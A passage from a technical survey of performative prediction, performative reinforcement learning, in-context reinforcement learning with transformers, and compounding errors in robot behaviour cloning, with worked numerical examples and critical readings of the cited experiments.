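A strongly convex loss has a single minimum. Swapping two hidden units in a transformer, along with their connections, gives different weights that make the same predictions. A minimum therefore has copies with the same loss, so the loss is not strongly convex in the transformer's weights.

The sensitivity condition can fail too. If a network always takes its most probable action, an arbitrarily small change in its weights may switch a price from 4 euros to 6, so no finite $\varepsilon$ limits the change in the data. Sampling actions from the predicted probabilities removes the jump, but $\varepsilon$ may still be large.

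Real training also uses finite data. The finite-sample version of the theorem requires $\varepsilon < m/(2\beta)$ and on the order of $(1/(\varepsilon\delta))^{d}$ records per round, where $\delta$ is the desired distance from the stable model and $d$ is the number of values in a record. A record of ten days of prices and sales has 20 values, so if $\varepsilon\delta = 0.1$, each round needs on the order of $10^{20}$ records. Later work replaced exact retraining with ordinary stochastic gradient methods and proved that these methods reach the same stable model from finite samples. But according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), those results still require $\varepsilon\beta/m < 1$.

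*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the first obstacle. Most losses used to train neural networks are convex in the network's predictions but not in its weights. By changing the definition of sensitivity, the paper proves convergence without requiring convexity in the weights. The result covers classifiers, not policies that choose a series of actions. Claim 3.1 of Wang and colleagues also doesn't require convexity, but it holds only if the network's actions change its inputs without changing the best answer to each input.

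The experiments behind the theory use models much simpler than a transformer. Perdomo and colleagues used logistic regression in a simulation based on real credit records, in which loan applicants adjust features such as their number of credit lines to get a better score. Wang and colleagues retrained transformers on their own histories in simulated markets, but the customers in those markets never changed their behaviour in response.

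### Policies that change rewards and transitions

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to Markov decision processes. Deploying a policy $\pi$ produces an environment whose rewards $r_\pi$ and transition probabilities $P_\pi$ depend on $\pi$. Stability and optimality mean the same as before, except that the policy maximizes total reward instead of minimizing loss.

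The smallest example has one situation and two actions. If a policy takes action $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. Whenever the policy uses $a$, $b$ has the higher reward, so retraining leads to a policy that always takes $b$ and averages $\tfrac12$ per step. A policy that takes $a$ with probability $\tfrac14$ would average $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/8$, because occasional use of $a$ raises the reward for $b$.

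Longer problems are harder because changes in the transitions also change which situations a policy can reach. Mandal and colleagues therefore optimise the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action, with later visits counting less. They subtract a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the squared length of this measure, which supplies the curvature that the rewards lack. Retraining converges if

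$$\lambda > 12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)\,N^4,$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions, and $N$ is one divided by one minus the discount factor.

With ten states, sensitivities of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the convergence condition requires $\lambda$ to exceed about two million. If each reward is at most 1, the discounted total is at most 10, so the penalty would dominate the objective and the policy would mostly spread its visits evenly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in practice a much smaller penalty can be enough. Mandal and colleagues simulated a grid on which one agent steers and others can override it. With $\lambda=1$, retraining converged when the other agents responded smoothly, but not when a small change in the first agent's policy could sharply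 change their response.

The grid is small enough to list every state. Mandal and colleagues leave neural-network policies for future work and warn that a stable policy may not exist for them. They note that data from the changed environment come only from the deployed policy, so their finite-data guarantee requires that policy to visit the situations and actions that the best policy to deploy next would use, and to do so often enough.

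People also take time to adjust to a new model. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets each environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. Suppose interest in the video moves only halfway towards $10+0.25\theta$ each week. With weekly retraining, the gap between interest and its stable value shrinks to less than 1% of its original size after ten weeks and ten retrainings. Retraining every four weeks takes sixteen weeks to reach that point but only four retrainings.

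Waiting like this discards the data from the weeks in between. Rank and colleagues propose a method that combines data from every round that used the same policy. If the environment changes slowly and the policy stays in place for $k$ rounds, the number of samples needed per round falls by a factor that approaches $k$. In their simulations, the method converged faster than either alternative, again on problems with a small, fixed set of states.

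### Searching for the optimal policy

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy, whereas all the methods above aim for a stable one. Their algorithm directly measures the effect of steering the environment. It perturbs the current policy slightly in random directions, evaluates each perturbed policy in the environment that policy produces, and uses the differences in performance to estimate which way to move.

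The video platform could do this from its stable level of 13.33. If it tried 12.33 and then 14.33, giving interest time to respond each time, it would measure payoffs of about 85.3 and 92.0. The slope is 3.33, so the platform would promote more, and repeated steps would bring it to 20. If it had evaluated both levels on the data from 13.33, the payoffs would have been equal.

Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm gets within any chosen distance of the highest value, but this value includes a bonus for randomness in the policy. The bonus must be large relative to how strongly the environment responds, and if the transitions respond too strongly, no bonus is large enough. The proof also requires every situation to keep a minimum probability of occurring.

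The number of policy evaluations grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. That may be practical in a simulator, but with real customers each evaluation means deploying a policy and waiting for people to react. Chen and Huang compared their algorithm with repeated retraining in one small simulation, and their algorithm reached higher values both with and without the bonus.

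### When the world also drifts

A shop's customers may respond to its prices while a recession changes demand for other reasons. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data in round $t$ as a mixture:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t.$$

The first part responds to the model. The second, $P_t$, is an environment shift that would happen anyway, and $\alpha_t$ is its share.

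Data that does not respond to the model can stabilise retraining. The convergence condition becomes $\varepsilon < m/((1-\alpha_{\min})\beta)$, where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest share of unresponsive data in any round. Suppose the response coefficient for the video is 1.2, but half the viewers have an average interest of 10 whatever the platform does. Average interest across all viewers is then $10+0.6\theta$, and retraining settles at 25 instead of diverging.

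If outside interest then rises by 1 every round, the stable level rises by 1.25 per round and retraining trails it by about 3.1. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss, compared with using each round's stable model, is at most proportional to the initial distance from the stable model plus that model's total movement. The platform doesn't need to know how much of the change it caused. But a low total extra loss means only that the platform has kept up with the stable models, which may be far from optimal.

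They also bound the extra loss, relative to each round's optimal model, of a method that perturbs deployed models much as Chen and Huang do. The bound grows with the number of weights and requires the performative risk to be convex. A transformer has at least thousands of weights, and nothing ensures that its performative risk is convex, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for transformers.

### Learning from people who have already reacted

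A platform may retrain a model on one group and then deploy it to another. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well such a model generalises when either group, or both, can react to its predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite.

Suppose existing subscribers respond to promotion as before, but promotion lowers new users' average interest to $10-0.25\theta$. Retraining on data from existing subscribers gives a promotion level of 13.33. At that level, new users' average interest is only 6.67 and the payoff from them is zero, although a promotion level of 6.67 would have earned 33.3.

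Rodemann and colleagues derive upper limits on this kind of error. The limits get looser as more people react to the model, so there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. They illustrate this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. If an employment office uses predicted risk to send more job seekers to training, it may help more of them, but its data provide a weaker guarantee about how the model will perform elsewhere. They also find that retraining on data the model has already distorted can improve the guarantee.

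### Which signals survive strong feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies feedback that is too strong for the original theorem to apply. The outcome is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as a video's quality, and a multiple of the model's prediction. Hardt proves that even if the second part is much larger, retraining can recover the relative sizes of the first part across items. This requires either a penalty on large predictions or a rule that rescales all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round.

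Suppose two videos have interest of 10 and 5 before promotion, and both have a response coefficient of 1.2. Under ordinary retraining, their promotion levels diverge. Doubling the cost term halves the level chosen in each round, and the levels settle at 12.5 and 6.25, the same 2:1 ratio as the original interest. With the doubled cost term, even if the platform starts by promoting only the video with less original interest, at a level of 40, the other video's level overtakes it after four rounds.

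In this simple model, the platform could also skip most of the retraining. The first three levels in the original example were 10, 12.5 and 13.125. The second increase is a quarter of the first, so the response coefficient is 0.25 and the baseline is $12.5-0.25\times10=10$. Hardt uses this calculation to find the stable model directly. Here the coefficient and baseline would also give the optimal level of 20, provided that the response stays linear well beyond the levels tried. Drift that the model didn't cause would distort the estimate.

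Hardt's conclusion that rankings come to reflect quality depends on how evenly the feedback acts. If one video has a baseline interest of 10 and a coefficient of 0.2, and another has 8 and 0.5, their stable levels are 12.5 and 16. The weaker video ends up with more promotion because its audience responds more strongly. A large enough penalty restores the order, but the platform would have to know it needed one. Hardt acknowledges that uneven feedback can change the relative sizes. The theory also assumes that every kind of input keeps appearing in the data, but this isn't true for a shop that never tries some of its prices.

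The paper applies the same reasoning to language models that learn from a mixture of real text and text from earlier versions. If 10% of each new training set is real, the remaining error shrinks by 10% each round and takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size. If all the old data is kept and 10% of each new batch is real, every further tenfold reduction multiplies the total number of rounds needed by about ten billion.

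These calculations assume a model that fits unlimited data exactly, and Hardt reports no experiments. Under this assumption, a model trained only on its own output never changes. A real language model learns from a finite sample, which can miss rare phrases, leaving the next version no examples to relearn them from.

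## Experiments with small transformers on bandit, pricing and control tasks

The theory gives conditions for convergence and upper limits on error, but it doesn't predict how much reward a real network loses by training on histories generated by another policy. Researchers can measure that loss in simulated tasks, where they know what the training data contain and can often compute the best action. Some experiments vary the source of the histories, and others vary the environment.

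### The same network with and without its own histories

Wang and colleagues trained two versions of the same transformer on each of four tasks for 130 rounds. One version trained only on logged histories. The other followed Algorithm 1 and, after round 50, also trained on its own histories. They measured regret after each round in 128 environments from the training distribution, so the kind of environment stayed the same while the source of the histories varied.

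| Task | Action | What the network must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pricing | A price from 0 to 30, given six market features | How demand depends on price and features |
| Newsvendor | An amount of stock, given four features | Demand and the cost of unsold units |
| Linear bandit | A point in a disc of radius 1 | The direction that earns most |
| Bandit | One of 20 options | Each option's average reward |

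The newsvendor problem is named after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing the day's demand. Wang and colleagues used the DPT architecture for the 20-option bandit and a 12-layer network based on GPT-2, an early language model, for the other tasks. In all four tasks, the version that trained on its own histories had lower average regret in every round after the switch.

Each version had only one training run per task, so the reported spread reflects differences among test environments, not random variation in training. If the two methods were equally good, Algorithm 1 would still win all four comparisons one time in sixteen.

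The two versions may also have had different amounts of training. The published settings imply 1,500 batches of 64 histories per round when training on logged data alone, but only 50 batches once the network generates part of the data. If the logged-only version continued at 1,500 batches per round, it made 30 times as many updates as the other version in the last 80 rounds, so a lack of training can't explain its higher regret. But its histories came from a fixed pool of a million samples, while the other version's data included new markets in every round. Training a third version on fresh logged histories would show whether the new markets account for any of the gain.

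### Logs that point to the best action

In their theory, Wang and colleagues assume that the logging policy uses only the history, but in their experiments the policy took the best action and sometimes added noise to it. It added noise at each of the first four steps and then with probability $2/\sqrt{t}$, which falls to 20% at step 100. About 64 of the 100 actions in a typical log were therefore exactly right. They chose this policy because they wanted logs that resembled the behaviour of a well-trained network, and because computing the ideal rule's actions would have taken too long.

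The choices in these logs are strong evidence of the best choice. In the 20-option bandit, noise moved the logged choice by one or two places, so if option 12 was the best, the log contained only options 10 to 14. A network could locate the best option from these numbers without using the rewards. In use, however, the network's first choice is a guess. If it picks option 12, the best option is within two places only a quarter of the time, whereas in the logs it always was. A network that relies on the logged pattern therefore makes the error called self-delusion, treating its own guess as evidence of where the best option is.

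Algorithm 1 can correct this error, and it also trains the transformer on histories that would otherwise be unfamiliar. The experiment doesn't separate these two benefits, so the gain may differ in size for logs of random prices, where only the sales give information about the best price.

A further test partly addresses this problem. Wang and colleagues replaced their logging policy in the bandit with UCB, a standard algorithm related to LinUCB, and with an equal mixture of the two. UCB isn't given the best option, yet final performance was similar in all three cases. All three networks also trained on their own histories, so Algorithm 1 evidently doesn't need logs that reveal the best option. It is unknown how a network trained only on UCB's logs would have compared.

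The researchers also varied the share of logged histories after round 50. Performance in the bandit was similar at 10%, 33% and 66%, even though their theoretical bound gets tighter as the logged share falls. Performance declined at 90%, but this could be because the network had too few self-generated histories rather than too small a proportion of them. With the usual 960 histories per round, the network gets only 7,680 of its own histories over 80 rounds at a logged share of 90%, compared with 51,200 at one third.

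### Acting during training is not always enough

The Online Decision Transformer is a Decision Transformer that keeps training while it acts. Wang and colleagues compared it with their method on a noiseless linear bandit. Both networks first trained on Thompson sampling runs from 100,000 environments, then acted in more environments from the same distribution and trained on the results. In new environments, the Online Decision Transformer did no better than choosing actions at random.

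Neither a lack of self-generated histories in training nor an environment shift caused this failure. Algorithm 1 learns to predict the optimal action, whereas a Decision Transformer learns to imitate recorded actions that preceded a requested return. Rewards in this task had no noise, but the hidden direction of the best action acted much like luck, since an action that earned a lot in one environment could earn little in another. Wang and colleagues also note that the Online Decision Transformer was designed for fine-tuning in the environment where it will be tested.

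The requested return may have made the task harder. The researchers asked for a total of 55, the highest in the training log. In the linear bandit they describe elsewhere, no action earns more than 1 on average, so 20 steps without noise could earn at most 20, and this comparison must have used larger rewards. If reward size also varied between environments, a total of 55 would have been impossible in most of them.

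### Noisier markets and longer runs

Wang and colleagues tested a pricing network under environment shift by changing the noise in demand. They trained it with a noise variance of 0.2 and tested it at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Its regret was highest at 0.3 but stayed below that of three standard pricing algorithms at every level. The shift was mild, however, because the standard deviation of the noise changed from 0.45 to 0.32 or 0.55, while their settings imply average demand of nearly four units at the best price.

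In another test, demand was linear in the market features for half of the training markets, and depended on the square of a weighted sum of those features for the other half. The transformer did better than the standard algorithms on a mixture of the two types and on each type alone. The standard algorithms assumed linear demand, which was wrong for the second type. The transformer was trained on both types, so testing it on one type changed only the mix of markets.

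Wang and colleagues also trained newsvendor networks on histories of 100 steps and then ran them for 200, without changing the market. They gave the networks only a window of recent steps, so the input didn't keep growing. The networks' orders stayed close to optimal after step 100, with lower regret than the standard methods.

The comparisons with standard algorithms need some caution. Those algorithms start without knowledge of the training distribution, which gives the transformer an advantage in short runs. The formulas printed for the two bandit algorithms are also odd, because their exploration terms don't shrink after an option's first trial. As written, Thompson sampling would never settle on an option, and UCB would stop deliberately exploring after trying each option once. This may be a misprint, but if the code used the same formulas, the transformer was compared with weak baselines.

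In *OMGPT*, Wang and colleagues report that the approach consistently outperforms established methods on a wider range of operations tasks, including when the environment changes over time or differs from the assumptions used to generate the training data. Their theory relates performance to the variety of training tasks and to how much the test tasks differ from them.

The researchers chose every simulated shift, so these tests can't show what happens when a simulator is wrong in a way nobody anticipated. They also provide no evidence about customers who remember last month's discount, because demand in these markets doesn't depend on past prices.

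### Training when nobody knows the best action

Real sales logs lack the optimal actions that Algorithm 1 uses as labels. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a transformer on logs like these by giving more weight to actions that turned out well. Their Decision Importance Transformer (DIT) uses two additional transformers to estimate each logged action's advantage $A$, which is how much more total reward it brings than the logging policy would average from the same situation. The policy network then imitates the logged actions, weighting each by $e^{A/\eta}$, with $\eta=1$.

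Suppose a log contains two prices equally often, and one earns 2 units more than the other, so their advantages are 1 and −1. A policy that fits the weighted log perfectly would choose the better price about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for ordinary imitation. A smaller $\eta$ would raise this percentage but make the policy depend more on the estimated advantages.

Dong and colleagues tested DIT in Dark Room, a ten-by-ten grid with a hidden goal. The moves in the logs were a mix of optimal and random ones, and earned less than 30% of the optimal reward. After training on 80 goals, the network had to find 20 others, starting with an empty history. DIT initially earned less than DPT and Algorithm Distillation, but it soon overtook both and continued to improve over 40 episodes.

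The contrast between supplied and self-generated histories was sharper in Miniworld, where the network receives a small colour image of a room and must reach the right one of four boxes. Dong and colleagues gave DPT the optimal action for situations in the log and expected DIT to do no better than DPT. DIT was competitive with DPT when the networks received histories that another policy had collected, but when they had to collect their own, DPT struggled while DIT gradually improved.

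DPT had the same weights and faced the same type of task in both tests, so it struggled with collecting or using its own histories. Dong and colleagues found the result surprising and didn't identify the cause. One possibility is self-delusion, because the logged players often knew the optimal move. Another is that DPT explored too little. DIT, however, trailed DPT slightly in a 20-option linear bandit and by more in a robot-arm task, and it still requires logs with reasonably good rewards.

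The transformer in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* predicts values and also needs no optimal labels. Lin and colleagues compared it with a transformer that imitates logged actions, using 100,000 runs of a ten-option linear bandit. The value-predicting transformer had lower regret whether the logged actions were chosen at random or by LinUCB, and its performance remained stable as the share of LinUCB runs fell.

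They also removed parts of the method in Dark Room. The table shows average reward, with 95% confidence intervals over 300 test episodes.

| Version | Random log | Expert log |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 14.46 ± 3.27 | 18.29 ± 4.06 |
| Trained on the rewards that followed in the log | 9.33 ± 3.01 | 13.77 ± 3.68 |
| No history in the input | 0.38 ± 0.61 | 0.34 ± 0.65 |

The network loses almost all of its reward without the history, so its performance depends on the quality of the information it collects. The intervals cover variation between episodes but not between training runs. Lin and colleagues write that random logs can produce better results than expert logs in Dark Room because random logs cover more situations, but the averages in this table are better for expert logs.

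Value prediction is particularly vulnerable to errors about actions missing from the log. The training target for each step includes the highest predicted value at the next step, so an overestimate for an untried action can enter the target. The log has no result to correct it. In bandit tests with five training runs, the researchers' stabilised version chose harmful untried actions less often than a basic version, but it did not eliminate the overestimation. Adding the penalty from CQL did not reliably improve the results further. The method also had difficulty with expert logs in Dark Key-to-door, where rewards are very sparse.

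### One model across hundreds of tasks

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) apply DPT on a much larger scale. Their transformer has 928 million weights and was trained on 710 million steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot control, driving and heating. They reserved 46 other tasks from the same domains for testing. They made the training logs by adding varying amounts of noise to a skilled demonstrator's actions. The demonstrator's own choices served as labels, and the model never acted during training.

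The researchers tested the model with two kinds of history. In one test, it received up to 2,500 steps from a demonstrator. In the other, it started with no history and added the results of its own actions. On the unseen tasks, the model performed about as well with either history in eight of the ten domains. It did worse with its own history in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, and in Bi-DexHands, where it controls two robotic hands.

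This is encouraging, because in most domains training on fixed logs evidently didn't prevent the model from working with histories it generated itself. But the two tests differ in more than who acted, since a demonstrator's history also contains better actions and is available from the start. Some tasks may also require little history, since the model came close to the demonstrator's performance in its first episode on the training tasks in four domains.

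Similar results with the two histories aren't always good results. With demonstrations, the model reached 102% of the demonstrator's performance in unseen driving tasks and 78% in CityLearn, an energy-management simulator, on a scale where random behaviour scores zero. Polubarov and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness without demonstrations to limited exploration. They also found that the model's action choices became more concentrated with more demonstrator data, as expected under posterior sampling. That test used the demonstrator's histories, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence develops correctly when it collects its own evidence.

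### Rewards that change what a model learns to ask

Dong, Lin, Polubarov and their colleagues all train on fixed logs for their main results, so those results don't repeat the comparison between logged and self-generated training histories. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) let models learn from the results of their own actions, but vary the reward instead of the source of the histories.

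The researchers use a game in which the model must identify a hidden target. It can call tools that return imperfect clues, or it can answer and end the game. The reward for a correct answer falls as the total cost of the calls rises. The tools, costs and budgets change from game to game, and the researchers can calculate the optimal policy exactly.

A tool call can be worth making even if its result alone can't change the answer. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to answer A and 20% to B, and the tool is right 75% of the time. If one result points to B, A is still more probable, at 57%. A policy that looks only one call ahead would therefore answer A immediately and be right 80% of the time. But if two results point to B, the probability of A falls to 31%, so B becomes the better answer. A policy that makes a second call whenever the first points to B would be right about 86% of the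 time, which is worthwhile if the calls use few resources.

Wu and colleagues trained one group of models on the final reward and another on immediate progress after each call. The first group behaved most like the optimal policy, and the second behaved most like a policy that looks one step ahead. Ordinary play might rarely reach histories where these policies choose different actions, so the researchers searched for such histories and fixed the test set before examining the models.

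They then varied how much credit a call received for later progress, from none to all of it. As the credit factor rose, the models' choices moved from the one-step policy towards the optimal one, crossing over between 0.5 and 0.7. The reward stopped favouring any suboptimal action in the test histories at some value between 0.90 and 0.95, and raising the factor further hardly changed the models' behaviour. Training on self-generated histories therefore doesn't ensure good exploration if the reward gives too little credit for information that becomes useful later.

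The same contrast appeared when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on text descriptions of the tools, and it persisted when they reworded the descriptions. The models' rewards collapsed when the descriptions were shuffled, which suggests that the models used the content of the text. The game still gave the models each tool's error rates and a fixed list of actions, which agents often lack in real software.

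Wu and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate three known algorithms, and the copies matched them closely. In longer runs, the copy of Q-learning, which learns action values from rewards, deteriorated more than the other two. Their theory shows that if a copy's action probabilities differ from the original's by at most $\epsilon$ after every permitted history, their expected final rewards differ by at most $BH\epsilon$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward and $H$ is the number of steps. With a maximum reward of 1, ten steps and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1. However, a low average error on a log doesn't establish that the condition holds after every permitted history.

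### Cost limits on unfamiliar tasks

Exploration can cause damage before a policy has learned which actions to avoid. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives each episode a cost budget and tests whether a model can stay within it while learning a new task from its history. The tests include rooms and simulated robots, with goals and obstacles in positions outside the training range. The model must handle this environment shift using histories generated by its own actions.

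SCARED trains the model by having it act, rewarding success and adding a penalty when an episode's expected cost exceeds the budget. Episodes below the budget incur no penalty, so the model doesn't gain from being more cautious than necessary. The penalty becomes stronger during training if the worst episode is over budget. In use, the model's weights stay fixed, but it receives the remaining budget as an input and acts more boldly when that budget is larger.

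Moeini and colleagues compared SCARED with a version of Algorithm Distillation trained on logs from safe reinforcement-learning algorithms. They report that SCARED earned more reward at lower cost. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-generated training histories, because SCARED optimises reward and cost directly while the other model imitates recorded actions. They also tried logs made by adding noise to optimal behaviour, similar to those used for *Vintix II*, and found that these lacked the variety needed for unfamiliar tasks. Polubarov and colleagues had more success with such logs, but they used far more tasks and tested on the same domains they trained on.

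A theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a policy that SCARED's updates converge to satisfies the budget and earns the highest reward possible within it. The theorem covers the tasks over which the method optimises, so the evidence for rearranged rooms comes only from experiments. The budget limits the expected cost, not the cost of each episode. A policy with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 20 in the other half satisfies a budget of 10, although half its episodes have twice that cost.

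## How errors grow over long tasks, and what robot trials show

A robot's bad action changes the situation it faces next, unlike a bad price in a bandit problem. If the gripper knocks over a cup, for example, the cup stays on its side. Robots often learn by behaviour cloning from recordings of a person operating the arm by remote control. These recordings contain few knocked-over cups, so one mistake can put the robot out of distribution, where it is more likely to make another.

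### Copying an expert for a hundred steps

Suppose a model copies an expert over 100 steps, with a 1% chance of an error at each step. If it recovers at once, it makes one wrong step on average. If it never recovers, every step after the first error is wrong too, and the average is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right)\approx 37.$$

If a model can't recover from an error, so that every later step is also wrong, doubling the length of a task can nearly quadruple the average number of wrong steps. With a 0.1% chance of a first error at each step, a 100-step task has about 5 wrong steps on average and a 200-step task has about 19.

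*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates the general bound from Ross and Bagnell (2010). Let $\epsilon$ be the average chance per step that the clone's action differs from the expert's, measured in situations that the expert visits. Over $H$ steps, the chance of at least one difference is at most $\epsilon H$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, an episode can lose at most $H$, so the average loss is at most $\epsilon H^2$. Ross and Bagnell found problems with only three states where the loss grows quadratically. This is still much slower than the exponential growth of $\mathcal{R}$ in the DPT bound.

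DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, trains the policy on situations that the policy itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the existing data, retrain on everything and return to step 2.

If $\epsilon$ now measures errors in the situations the learner reaches, the average loss is at most $\mu\epsilon H$. The recoverability $\mu$ is the most reward the learner can lose from one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a robot that can pick up a dropped block, $\mu$ is small and the bound grows linearly with $H$. If the block breaks when dropped, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is again quadratic in $H$.

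The original procedure makes the robot hard for a human expert to steer because it keeps switching control between the expert and the policy, as *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) explains. Many teams instead use a human-gated version, in which a person watches the robot, takes over when it gets into trouble and then hands control back. The person corrects only some of the situations that the policy reaches, so the linear bound doesn't strictly apply.

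### Why length need not hurt

The quadratic bound takes the error rate $\epsilon$ as given, but $\epsilon$ depends on training, and longer demonstrations make small error rates easier to detect. A policy with a 1% error rate would disagree with the expert at least once in about 63% of 100-step demonstrations, so ten demonstrations would almost certainly reveal a disagreement.

A simple calculation extends this to many candidate policies. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and one of a million candidates copies the expert exactly. After 1,000 demonstrations, there is at least a 95% chance that every candidate that matches all of them would deviate from the expert in at most 1.7% of new episodes. This limit is the same whether an episode has 10 steps or 10,000.

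Foster and colleagues prove a more general result for behaviour cloning with log loss (cross-entropy). If the total reward of an episode has a fixed maximum, the bound on lost reward doesn't depend on $H$. If each step has its own reward, the bound grows linearly with $H$, as in DAgger's best case. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, asking the expert for corrections can't improve on this guarantee.

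The result holds only if the candidate policies include the expert and the same policy applies at every step. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns. It can also return when the expert acts partly at random, unless mistakes are recoverable. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the loss, as a share of the total reward, didn't rise with the length of the task. Results for a transformer that generated text were similar but less clear-cut.

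### Continuous actions and two systems that look the same

A policy that chooses from a finite set of actions can match the expert exactly, but when actions are continuous, even setting a joint to 30.02 degrees instead of the expert's 30 counts as a mismatch. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the average distance from the expert's action shrinks in proportion to the amount of data, yet the chance of an exact match stays at zero. Counting the episodes with any deviation then gives no useful guarantee, because every episode has one.

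For some tasks, the error in use is provably at least of order $1.05^H$ times the error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the number of steps. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The growth is surprising because the tasks are stable in a strong sense, with disturbances fading exponentially both when the robot receives no commands and when the expert is in control.

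The proof relies on two systems that the demonstrations can't tell apart. In the following version, two numbers $x$ and $y$ describe the robot's state, $u$ and $v$ are its commands, and a prime marks the next step:

$$\text{A:}\quad x'=1.2x+0.3y+u,\qquad y'=-0.3x+0.6y+v$$

$$\text{B:}\quad x'=-0.95x+0.3y+u,\qquad y'=0.6y+v$$

Without commands, both systems settle. In A, a positive $x$ pushes $y$ down, and a negative $y$ then pulls $x$ back. Each system has its own expert, who brings $x$ to zero in one step. All the demonstrations start with $x$ at zero, so they contain only the commands $u=-0.3y$ and $v=0$, which are the same in both systems.

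Suppose a learner copies $u=-0.3y$ and a small error moves $x$ away from zero. The demonstrations don't show how to respond, so the learner has to guess a correction $ax$. In A, this gives $x'=(1.2+a)x$, because copying the expert has cancelled the $0.3y$ that would have pulled $x$ back. In B, it gives $x'=(-0.95+a)x$. A correction of $a=-1.2$ returns $x$ to zero in one step in A, but more than doubles the size of $x$ at each step in B. The best compromise is $a=-0.125$, which makes the size of $x$ grow by 7.5% per step in both. An error of 0.001 then grows to about 1.4 after 100 steps.

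In the full proof, the first error comes from a part of the task where the expert's action is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the construction and found that during training, the policies' error on held-out demonstrations fell while their error when controlling the system rose. Random commands eventually did better than every trained policy tried, because they don't interfere with the system's own stability.

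The theorem applies to any training method that uses only the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning. It assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to commands. The policy must also be smooth and have no memory, and any randomness in its actions must be the same in every situation. If the system may be unstable without control, errors can grow exponentially with every kind of policy.

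These are worst cases, and many robots are easier to control. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, note that when a command specifies the position to move to, the next state is approximately the commanded position. The worst case then grows quadratically with the number of steps instead of exponentially.

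### Ways round the exponential bound

A policy with memory could try one correction and switch to the other if $x$ grows. Robot engineers more often use action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the result (open-loop execution).

Suppose the learner reads $x$ and $y$, then executes a chunk of 30 commands, ignoring $x$ because the demonstrations never varied it. During the chunk, its commands don't react to changes in $y$, so they don't cancel the pull that stabilises A. By the end of each chunk, $x$ has shrunk to 47% of its value at the start in A and 21% in B. Ten commands would be too few, because $x$ would end the chunk 51% larger than it started in A.

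In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that sufficiently long action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. They argue that many robot arms meet this condition, because the policy only sets a target and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards it.

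Randomness can help too, if it depends on the situation. In the example, the learner could toss a coin at each step to choose between $a=-1.2$ and $a=0.95$. The first removes the error and the second multiplies it by 2.15. After ten steps, fewer than one run in a thousand has any error left, but in those runs the error is about 2,100 times its original size. This is better than steady growth in every run if the damage one run can do is limited.

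A diffusion policy can produce this kind of randomness because it starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and chunking improved it further. They regard this as preliminary evidence that diffusion policies help even when the expert is simple and predictable.

The third remedy is to vary the demonstrations. If some had started with $x$ away from zero, the learner would have seen the right correction. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's data cover a wide enough region and the expert keeps the system stable. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's commands in some demonstrations, so the expert has to correct the resulting disturbances without waiting for a trained policy to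 make mistakes. In one simulated running task, this worked about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly. In another, DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies reached poor situations.

### Do chunks help by limiting errors?

Chunking is now nearly universal in robot learning, including in vision-language-action models (VLAs), transformers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The usual justification is that chunking limits compounding errors. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, using diffusion policies instead of VLAs.

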